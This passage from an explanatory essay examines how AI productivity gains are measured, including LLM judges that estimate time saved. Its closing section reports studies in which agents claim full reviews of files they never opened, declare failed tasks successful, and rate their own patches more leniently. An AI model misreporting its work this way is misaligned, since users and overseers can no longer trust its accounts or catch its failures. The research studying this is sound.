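where growth is a multiple of the old level. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives increases of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% for the five later stages, compared with measured increases of 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The fit is good, but Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to match these very numbers. The formula also sets a ceiling. Even with unlimited code, the next stage could grow by no more than about 59%.

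Interactive agents have already exceeded that limit, raising the number of files changed by 187%. The researchers think agents also do some of the work at later stages, which autocomplete never did. If so, the bottleneck is moving, and today's ratio of code to releases is a poor guide to next year's.

Some of the apparent loss comes from how the researchers measured the gains. AI writes wordier code, which inflates the top rows. The averages also give every developer equal weight, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who produce most of the output. A firm's total commits would therefore rise less than the table suggests. The last column adds up three separate effects, as the researchers didn't follow one group from no tools to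 all three.

Nobody assigned these tools at random, and people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Even if busyness explains that whole increase, an effect of that size can't account for a rise of 109%. The figure for releases is less certain. Users of Claude Code published 29% more releases, but the estimates were about 1% for GitHub's interactive agent and zero for OpenAI's Codex.

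The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people simply don't have more time to find and try them. They also have no data on software that companies build for internal use, which may be very valuable even if it has only a dozen users.

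Much office work has similar stages. If the analyst in the earlier example writes twice as many market reports but one partner has to approve each one, the firm's clients may receive hardly any more than before.

### An hour a week in Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about their use of chatbots and compared the answers with official records of earnings and hours. Users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week, but the records showed no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Yotzov and colleagues summarise the finding as near-zero effects on earnings and employment as of 2024, so it applies to chatbots that came before today's agents.

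The 2.8% is far below the gains of 15% or more that randomised trials had found in the same occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that the trials concentrated on the jobs where chatbots help most, and that many ordinary workplaces lack the training and other investments that make the tools effective. A firm that applies a trial's percentage to its whole payroll will overstate its gains for both reasons.

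The records of pay and hours can't show whether workers saved the hour, because a salaried employee who finishes early has the same contract and the same pay. The study is good evidence that early chatbots were not yet changing wages or staffing on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about output, which the records don't measure.

### Survey answers and chat logs

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared workers' reports of their AI use with vendors' logs of what people typed. They showed American workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. From four rounds of this survey, the last in May 2026, they calculated each task's share of all AI use and compared it with the shares that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft researchers had derived from chats.

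| | OpenAI logs | Anthropic logs | Microsoft logs |
|--|--|--|--|
| Correlation with the survey | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Correlation with OpenAI logs | – | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with Anthropic logs | 0.38 | – | 0.08 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The logs match one another about as poorly as they match the survey, so they can't be used to check whether the workers' answers are accurate. Bick and colleagues also didn't compare any worker's answers with that worker's own chats, so the result doesn't show that workers misreport their use of AI.

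They trace much of the disagreement to how software sorts chats into tasks. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data, this would count as researching a topic on the official task list, but a classifier that doesn't know the user's occupation may file it under data analysis, which isn't on the list for economics professors. Similarly, over 15% of the OpenAI chats were filed under "Edit written materials or documents", though only 2.4% of workers have an occupation whose list includes that task. A few such catch-all categories cause most of the mismatch. The rankings of tasks agree better than the shares do, with rank correlations with the survey between 0.35 and 0.57. Merging the 332 tasks into nine broad groups raises the survey's correlation with the OpenAI and Anthropic logs to nearly 0.6, but leaves it at 0.2 for Microsoft.

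The choice of source matters to anyone who uses task shares to estimate a total gain. If every task needs about the same number of chats, Bick and colleagues show that

total gain = a × Σ cₜgₜ

where a is the share of all work that AI assists, cₜ is task t's share of AI use and gₜ is the gain on that task. Suppose AI assists a quarter of a firm's work and raises productivity by 30% in editing and 5% in management. If the logs put 60% of AI use under editing and the rest under management, the total gain is 5%. If a survey puts only 10% under editing, it is about 1.9%. Nothing about the work or the AI has changed between the two estimates.

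Logs also can't be used to measure a, because they contain no data on people who don't use the product. Bick and colleagues note that one Anthropic estimate of the economy-wide gain instead assumes that everyone uses AI for the tasks that suit it. In their survey, no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and most were below 50%. But the survey covers only ten tasks per worker, and its results depend on what people count as regular use.

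### When a gain is missing from the accounts

AI may benefit a firm without the benefit showing in its results, partly because results vary for many other reasons. Suppose growth in revenue per worker has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across firms, and AI adds 0.6 points. A trial that gave AI to half its firms would need about 4,400 firms in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A single company could not detect it by comparing this year with last.

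The benefit may also go to workers, who may have an easier week, or to customers, who may get a better service at the same price. It may also take years to appear in the figures, as it did with computers. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and, as Rogelberg recounts, American productivity growth picked up between 1995 and 2005. Economists disagree about what today's national figures show. Rogelberg quotes Torsten Slok, who sees no sign of AI in them, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who credits AI for a 2.7% rise in American productivity in 2025.

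The trouble with this reply is that it would fit a worthless product equally well. It becomes testable once its defenders say where the benefit has gone, because each possibility should leave traces closer to the work than the annual accounts:

| Where the gain might be | What records should then show |
|--|--|
| Delayed | Revenue per worker rises first in the teams that got AI first |
| In quality that customers don't pay for | Fewer errors and complaints, and higher marks from assessors who don't know which work involved AI |
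| With the workers | Less time actually worked for the same output |
| Held up at a later stage | Longer queues for review or approval |
| In Cadillac tasks | More reports, features or apps that hardly anyone uses |
| Nowhere | None of the improvements above |

Many firms already keep some of these records, but they usually lack a comparison group because they give everyone the tool at once or let the most eager teams go first. If they gave teams the tool in random order, the teams still waiting for it would serve as a comparison group.

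## When an AI estimates the time it saved

Few firms have a comparison group, but AI vendors have transcripts of what people asked for and what the AI produced. Anyone with access to the transcripts can have a language model read each one and estimate how long the work would have taken a person. Researchers call a model that grades work or estimates a quantity this way an LLM judge. The method needs no survey or trial, so one study can cover thousands of kinds of work. But the result depends on how well the model can estimate the time a person would have needed for a job that no person did.

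### Two questions about each conversation

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) applied the method to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot website of their employer, Anthropic. Claude read each conversation and answered two questions.

One was how many hours a competent professional would need to do what the assistant had done. The prompt told Claude to assume that this person had the right skills, background information and tools. The other was how many minutes the user had spent on the work with Claude, allowing for the number and complexity of the messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and time to think and review. The saving is then

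saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

Nobody timed the users, so both numbers in the formula are Claude's guesses.

The researchers sorted the conversations into the tasks on O*NET, the US government's list of what each occupation does. They took the median estimate for each task, because Claude sometimes gave extreme answers, such as several years for a programming task, and then averaged the medians. By these estimates, the work would have taken an average of about 90 minutes without AI and cost about $55 in wages, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. The saving ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

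The professional in the prompt may be very different from the user. If a shop owner asks Claude for a contract, Claude estimates how long a lawyer would take to write it, but without Claude the shop owner might have copied an old contract or not used one. The prompt also doesn't cover whether the contract was any good. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that the estimate overstates the saving if Claude's work is worse than a professional's.

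### Why consistent estimates can be wrong

Tamkin and McCrory tested the AI's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI in two ways. They first reworded the prompt, for example by asking about a "skilled professional" instead of an "employee with appropriate skills", and compared the answers on 1,800 conversations. The logarithms of the estimated times had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions.

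This shows that Claude's answers are stable, but the same model reading the same transcript will tend to make the same mistakes whichever prompt it gets. Correlation also ignores scale. If all of Claude's estimates were twice the true time, the correlation between prompts would be just as high, but a task estimated at 90 minutes would really take 45, and an estimated saving of 80% would be 60%.

The other test compared Claude's estimates with the actual time spent on 1,000 software tasks. The tasks came from open-source projects that had recorded both the developers' forecasts and the time the work took.

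| Who estimated | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation of logarithms |
|--|--|--|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tasks with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is a fair description of how well they rank tasks by length. But the gap is larger when the comparison uses the logarithms of the times, which also reflect how much longer one task is than another. On that measure, the developers' forecasts account for about 45% of the variation in tracked times and Claude's for about 21%.

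Claude had a harder job than the developers, because it had only the title and description of each task, while they knew the code. It might do better with a full transcript. But this means the researchers tested Claude on a different problem from the one in the main study, and only for software. They did not test its estimates of how long users spent working with AI.

Claude's estimates were also compressed, meaning too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. Some compression is normal when a forecaster has little information, because the safest guess is close to the average, but it can still distort the savings badly. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes without AI and 10 with it, but the judge puts the unassisted time at 40 minutes. The estimated saving rises from 50% to 75%. If another task takes ten hours without AI and two with it, but the judge puts the unassisted time at five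 hours, the estimated saving falls from 80% to 60%. The judge would wrongly conclude that AI saves a larger share of the time on the short task. Tamkin and McCrory also found that Claude overestimated more often than it underestimated, which would raise the average estimated saving.

### Checking outside the chat

A saving of 80% on 90 minutes leaves 18 minutes of work with AI. Small changes to these numbers make a large difference:

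| | Without AI | With AI | Saving | Speed-up |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| As the judge estimates | 90 min | 18 min | 80% | 5× |
| Plus 30 minutes of checking outside the chat | 90 min | 48 min | 47% | 1.9× |
| And the task would really have taken an hour | 60 min | 48 min | 20% | 1.25× |

Together, the two corrections reduce the speed-up from 5 times to 1.25 times, though neither is extreme. Half an hour is not long to spend checking work that would take an hour or more to do, and many of the judges' estimates are off by more than the difference between 60 and 90 minutes.

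The prompt asked Claude to include time users spent running code or carrying out suggestions elsewhere, so the 18 minutes may already include an estimate of some of this work. But Tamkin and McCrory say that they cannot account for time people spend validating Claude's work outside the conversation, and that their figures probably overstate the gains to some degree. They also note that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time.

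In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The careful analyst saved 62% of the 90 minutes and the careless one 93%. If the careful analyst does the checking in a separate window, the two transcripts could be identical, and a judge would then estimate the same saving for both.

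Lijo proposes reporting the errors that get through alongside the time, and calculating how long an error would have to take to fix before the faster method stops saving time. The careless analyst saved an extra 28 minutes by skipping the check but let two errors through, so skipping it saves time overall only if the errors take less than 14 minutes each to fix later.

Lijo reworked the figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, to see how much checking can matter. An expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and, judging by how long graders took, 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced its attempt in about 4.5 minutes. OpenAI announced that AI models could do these tasks "roughly 100x faster", but that figure counted only the model's time. If an expert reviews every output, the speed-up is at most 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109),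 or about 3.6, even if none needs redoing. If the expert redoes the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5's work was not rated better than an expert's, the speed-up drops to 1.12.

AI agents make this problem larger because they produce so much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An estimate based on what employees typed doesn't account for the time they spend reading that output or for how much of it they leave unread.

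### Seven people at METR

In February 2026 Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, published a version of the method for coding agents, with two useful changes. She used 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had generated with Claude Code in January.

First, the judge counted only work that succeeded. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the accepted output. Work that the user rejected or abandoned counted as zero, as did setting up the agents, which nobody would need to do without AI.

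Second, Deng calculated the time with AI from the transcripts' timestamps. She added up every ten-minute window in which the person had typed at least one message, and counted a window once even if the person was running several agents in it. This is safer than asking a model for an estimate, since models estimate even their own speed poorly. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), leading models' median estimates of how long they would take to complete a task were four to six times too long. But Deng's method can still miss time spent checking, such as half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing a message.

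The judge's estimates of the time without AI were about 1.5 to 13 times the time people had spent, a saving of between 33% and 92%. One person, who ran more than two main agents at once on average and used Claude Code for over 11 hours on a typical active day, had a factor of 11.6, while the other six had factors between 2.1 and 6.3. In the most extreme transcript, the person typed two messages asking for an evaluation of 23 software tools, and the judge estimated that the work would take 785 minutes without AI, 196 times as long as the person had spent. Few people would spend 13 hours comparing 23 tools by hand, so this may well be a Cadillac task.

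Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four people had estimated the unassisted time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person had estimated eight more from the resulting code and task descriptions. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the correlation between their logarithms was 0.83. Developers in Anthropic's test had a lower correlation, 0.67, but they were predicting tracked times, whereas METR's judge was compared only with other people's estimates.

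In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was longer than the human one. Deng also asked several staff members, at the end of a day's work or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made them. All of their answers were below the judge's central estimate, and most were below its 90% confidence interval.

These comparisons don't prove that the judge's estimates are wrong, because workers misjudge their gains too. If the staff were as optimistic as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the judge's estimates would be even less accurate than the comparisons suggest. But METR's staff gave the lowest figures in its later survey, so they may have underestimated their gains.

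### A soft upper bound

Deng calls the factor "a soft upper bound" on how much more productive the person became, for several reasons. The judge tends to count the agent as successful if the user leaves without complaining. It reads each transcript separately, so it can credit work that the user undoes in the next session. It also estimates the time a generally experienced engineer would need, while the staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish faster.

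People also use AI for things they would not otherwise do. One staff member estimated the time for eight pieces of work, of which three and a half would not have happened without AI. Those three and a half made up about 47% of the time the person estimated all eight would have taken unassisted. If someone with a factor of 4 had the same share of extra work, and that work was worthless, the factor would fall to about 2.1.

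The factor also covers only the hours spent with Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, an overall factor of 2.5.

The bound is soft because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI. A person who gained even more from a chatbot during the rest of the day could exceed it, though Deng thinks this unlikely for these seven people. A judge applied to other work also won't necessarily overestimate how long the work would take without AI, as a software vendor's system illustrates.

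### Scaling the judge to match the customers

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, already runs an LLM judge for its customers and describes it in *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026). The judge discards sessions that produced nothing useful, such as those where the customer rejected all the code, and estimates how many hours an engineer would have needed for the rest. Cognition suggests converting the hours to money using engineers' salaries.

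To test the judge, Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 of their sessions would have taken without Devin. The judge's estimates were about half as long as the users', so the company roughly doubled them. On the 233 sessions it had not used to develop the prompts, about half of the doubled estimates were within a factor of two of the user's, and the logarithms of the judge's and users' estimates had a correlation of 0.74.

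Cognition's judge and METR's therefore differed from people's estimates in opposite directions. Cognition had told its judge to be conservative, which may explain part of the difference, and Devin's users may have given more generous estimates than METR's staff. Without tracked times, nobody can tell which judge was closer to the truth. Cognition assumed that its users were right when it scaled up the judge's estimates, so its system now gives customers estimates close to what they already believed. The company acknowledges that the people it interviewed knew who was asking, and that this might have biased their answers.

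Cognition argues that individual errors cancel out over many sessions. Random errors do, but if users generally overestimate how long the work would have taken, adding more sessions will not correct the total. The company calls its totals conservative because the users' own total was 1.4 times as high even after the scaling, but this makes them conservative only relative to what users said. The totals also count the hours the delivered work would have taken, without subtracting the time people spent instructing Devin and reviewing its code.

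### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, adapted Deng's method in 2026 to study people who build AI. The code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is public, so Epoch could examine 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. It focused on 41 core contributors. Three models from different companies estimated how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch used the middle estimate for each change, then added up each person's estimated hours for each day.

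| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
|--|--|--|--|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch's headline comparison is between 2% in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. The 2% represents just two days, so the rise from about 1% in late 2025 is better evidence.

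An unaided person cannot do 24 hours of work in a day, so a day estimated to contain that much is direct proof of a speed-up only if the estimate is close to the true number of hours. The models' estimates are least reliable on that number. The three models ranked pull requests by length almost identically (correlations of 0.95 to 0.98), but for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice the true figure, a day estimated at 24 hours contains 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could manage without AI.

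The trend is more convincing, since a constant error would affect every quarter equally, but the error may not be constant. The judges estimate the time needed to reproduce the exact change, so if AI writes longer code than a person would for the same function, the estimates could rise as engineers rely on it more. Epoch also had to infer which days people worked from the dates on their code, and it has no independent record to check its inferences against.

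Epoch says its estimates give only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. It also says METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't validate Epoch's numbers, because METR's judge read whole transcripts while Epoch's judges saw mainly code changes.

### From a conversation to the economy

Tamkin and McCrory went on to estimate what their savings would mean for the United States. They used Hulten's theorem, weighting the gain on each task by its share of the national wage bill. Claude supplied some of the weights too. It estimated, for instance, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. METR (2026) summarises the calculation as

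0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

where 0.11 is the share of work that people regularly use Claude for, and 5 is the speed-up implied by a saving of 80%. Spread over ten years, this adds about 1.8% a year to labour productivity, which would double the growth rate since 2019. Tamkin and McCrory assumed that everyone adopts AI within the decade and that AI doesn't improve, and they present the figure as an exercise rather than a prediction.

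The mismatch METR found between particular requests and whole categories of work can be very large. One O*NET category covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on all these documents, including two hours on memos for which someone has already supplied the source material, and Claude makes only those memos five times faster. The same documents would now take 8.4 hours, a speedup of 1.19 times for the category. The economy-wide formula uses ln 5, or 1.61, when it should use ln 1.19, or about 0.17, so it overstates the gain in this category about nine times.

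The error would be hard to notice from outside because the secretary may use the spare time to write more memos. Documents would then still take ten hours a week, and nearly all the memos given to Claude would indeed be finished five times faster.

Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations from November 2025 in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Claude estimated that the average task would take a person 3.1 hours without AI and about 15 minutes with it. The earlier study's estimate of the time without AI was 1.4 hours. The new figure seems to be a plain average over conversations, which a few extreme estimates can raise, so the increase probably doesn't mean that people had started bringing Claude much longer tasks.

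The economy-wide result was again 1.8 points a year, but this does not independently confirm the earlier result. According to a footnote in the report, the researchers counted only tasks that made up at least 0.02% of conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced the earlier result. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points.

Anthropic then corrected for failures by multiplying the gain on each task by Claude's success rate. This lowered the result to 1.2 points using data from Claude.ai and to 1.0 using data from businesses that build on Anthropic's models. Claude also judged the success rates, and a model may overrate its own work. The correction also counts a failed attempt as no gain, but it is usually a loss. A person who spends 18 minutes with Claude and then does the 90-minute task by hand has spent 108 minutes.

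The result also changes if tasks within a job depend on one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain, and the estimate falls from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. Correcting for failures as well gives 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for businesses. With an elasticity of 1.5, people can concentrate on what AI does best, and the estimate without the correction for failures rises to between 2.2 and 2.6. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this range, although the single figure of 1.8 is much easier to quote.

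### What the method is good for

A trial like METR's has to pay its participants, but transcripts already exist as a by-product of the work. A model can read 100,000 of them, covering tasks from menu planning to legal drafting. Transcripts also record how people use AI in practice, including running several agents at once, whereas developers in METR's trial worked on one job at a time. Trials have also become harder to run as developers grow less willing to work without AI. METR lists transcripts among the sources it wants to explore.

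The method is best suited to tracking change. Suppose a judge always overestimates the time without AI by half. If the true speed-up rises from 2 to 4, the judge will report a rise from 3 to 6, which is also a doubling. The percentage of time saved preserves the trend less well, since the true figure rises from 50% to 75% but the reported one rises from 67% to 83%. The speed-up ratio is therefore the better measure for following a trend.

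This works only while the error stays the same. The error could change when researchers switch to a newer judge, but they can check by running the new judge on old transcripts. Work moving out of the chat is harder to correct for. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more work now consists of long tasks that agents carry out. Anthropic added a survey, partly to learn about effects outside users' sessions.

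Researchers could measure the error with a randomised trial. They would give people AI for a random half of their jobs, time all the jobs and have a judge estimate the time saved from the transcripts alone. They could then compare the judge's average estimate with the measured average saving, but they couldn't check its estimate for any single job. They would have to include the time spent checking the work and count the errors that remain in both halves. Deng lists a comparison with a trial among the work still to do, and none of the validations by Anthropic, METR and Cognition included such a comparison.

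## When an AI reports on its own work

To estimate time saved, an LLM judge uses a record of what happened. But the person who asked for the work often reads only the agent's final message, since agents can produce more than people have time to check. That message is the agent's own account of what it did and how well it went.

The main experiments on agents' accounts of their own work tested the facts that a value claim rests on, such as whether the agent did the work and whether it succeeded. They did not ask agents what the work was worth. Suppose a firm has an agent review 200 contracts that a lawyer would read in six minutes each, and counts 20 hours saved. If the agent opened only 140 of them, the count is six hours too high, even if it reviewed those 140 well.

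### Files that nobody opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on jobs of this kind. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each requiring a one-page brief based on between 100 and about 500 files. Two tasks involve documents (a software team's backlog and a set of mathematical proofs) and three involve code, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews. The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents to hide anything.

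A file counted as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line from it that appears in no other file. This test was lenient, because a keyword search that printed one such line was enough, although a list of file names wasn't. Files opened by subagents (helper agents that the main agent can start) also counted.

Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model compared the agents' reports in those runs with the lists of unopened files and sorted them into three groups:

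| What happened | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|--|--|--|--|
| Opened every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls into either of the last two rows. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs, had misleading reports.

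The models' reports were misleading in different ways. When Qwen3.8-27B left files unopened, its reports claimed a full review 74% of the time and, in another 9% of cases, didn't mention the unopened files. Grok-4.6's reports made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but another 66% didn't mention the gap. A checker who looked only for false statements would rank Grok as the most honest of the twelve models, although about three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

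The test is so lenient that it misses some false claims. Only 19.3% of runs read every line, and 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines. An agent that read only a little of each file but claimed to have read them all in full would still be counted in the first row. So would an agent that read everything and said it hadn't, which means the benchmark can't detect underclaims.

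The last column of the table comes from defects that the researchers planted in the files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents missed defects mostly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when their tools had returned all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more defects, probably in part because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. But their readers at least knew that the rest still needed checking. The percentages pool different models and tasks, so the factor of 1.8 is only a rough guide to how much worse a falsely "complete" review is.

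A model can also open the right file and still give a false report. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then approved the proof. It also reported that it had checked the argument line by line.

### More helpers, fewer warnings

In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to use subagents or forbade it. Each condition had 600 runs:

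| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|--|--|--|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

A user would be better off with subagents, even though the rise from 80.7% to 93.8% may suggest that they made the reports less honest. With subagents, the reviews found more defects, and the number of misleading reports fell by a third. Warnings that a review was incomplete nearly disappeared, but the remaining gaps may have been harder to notice, since the average run with subagents opened 97% of the files.

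Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary office work. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. Newer models may behave better. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OverclaimBench. But those flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so they don't show whether false reports also fell by half.

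### Failures reported as successes

An agent can do everything it says it did and still fail at the task. In a false success, an agent reports that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it isn't. For example, a customer-service agent might announce a refund that isn't recorded in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often this happens on two existing benchmarks.

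One of them, AppWorld, simulates personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. At the end of a task, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret its prose. A set of programs tests whether the apps are in the correct state. The agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of 1,879 runs that failed these tests.

That figure is a share of failed runs, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of all the agents' reports were false. It excludes runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. It also excludes two of the four agent designs, which wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. The models are old, from the time of GPT-4o.

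The other benchmark, tau2-bench, tested newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations, and 616 of the failures, or 36%, ended with a message that the agent had done what the customer wanted. Advani classified these messages using word patterns, and the results agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. When that model falsely reported success, its reasoning tended to include an argument that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

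False success also varied by type of task, making up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the state of the system independently, which may be why the agents made so few false claims there. Advani had only one set of tasks with this feature and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

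How much false success inflates a value claim depends on how often the agent fails in the first place. Let p be the share of tasks the agent completes and f the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it also reports all its real successes, then

reported successes ÷ real successes = 1 + f(1 − p)/p

On tau2-bench, p is about 0.82 and f about 0.36, so a count of completed tasks based on the agents' own messages would be about 8% too high. If agents completed only half of their tasks and f stayed the same, the count would be 36% too high, and if they completed a fifth, it would be 144% too high. A firm that counts tasks this way will therefore make its largest errors on the work that AI does worst. In AppWorld, f fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest, but a drop of that size offsets only a little of the effect. The formula also leaves out the cost of repairs,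 which can be large if nobody discovers the failure until a customer complains.

### Grading its own patch

Some coding tools ask an agent to rate its work before a person sees it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model grades work differently when it has just produced that work. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated each patch's correctness out of 10. The software's own tests then determined which patches worked.

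The researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means every working patch was rated above every broken one, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

| Where the model rated the patch | AUROC |
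|--|--|
| In a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message | 0.99 |
| In the next turn of the conversation in which it wrote the patch | 0.92 |
| In the same reply in which it wrote the patch | 0.89 |

The ratings put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order when they were given in a new conversation, and about eleven in a hundred when they were given in the same reply. The ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones, so a firm that accepts every patch above a certain rating would accept more broken ones.

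Telling the model that it wrote the patch barely changed its risk ratings. When the patch stayed in the user's message and only the label changed ("you wrote this", "another model wrote this" or no label), a model's average ratings of insecure patches typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. The label leaves the model in the position of a reviewer who receives somebody else's patch. The researchers got the large effect only when they placed the patch where the model's own earlier output normally appears.

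Presenting work as a model's own isn't enough to make the model more lenient either, at least when it rates code correctness. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches laid out as if it had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Khullar and colleagues suggest that having produced an answer acts as a commitment that influences later judgement, but they don't know the mechanism. More reasoning before the rating did not consistently help. In some tests on simulated computer use, models were more lenient even on actions they had not generated, so the explanation can't be quite the same everywhere.

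A company that checks its self-grading tool on a fixed set of patches from elsewhere will see a score of 0.99 but get 0.89 in use. An easy remedy is to copy the patch into a new conversation before asking for a rating. The LLM judges that estimate time saved from finished transcripts probably avoid most of this bias, because they don't continue the conversation in which the work was done. The models in the experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions with many turns.

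Having a model check the work in a new conversation doesn't solve the problem of false success. Advani had five models read the customer-service conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. None scored an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion.

### Credit and blame in a game

Grading a patch concerns the quality of the work, while dividing the credit for a joint result is closer to the question of value. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied how AIs divide credit, using a game that 764 people had already played.

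Two players forage for food along a line of nine locations. Locations further along have more food but a higher risk of a predator attack. Each player chooses a location, the pair forages at the midpoint of the two choices, and they split the gain or loss equally. After each round, each player rates their own share of the responsibility on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. This share is called credit after a harvest and blame after an attack.

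People took more credit for harvests than blame for attacks, by an average of 0.081. For 800 AI agents playing in pairs, the gap was 0.031, so the agents were less self-serving than people on this measure.

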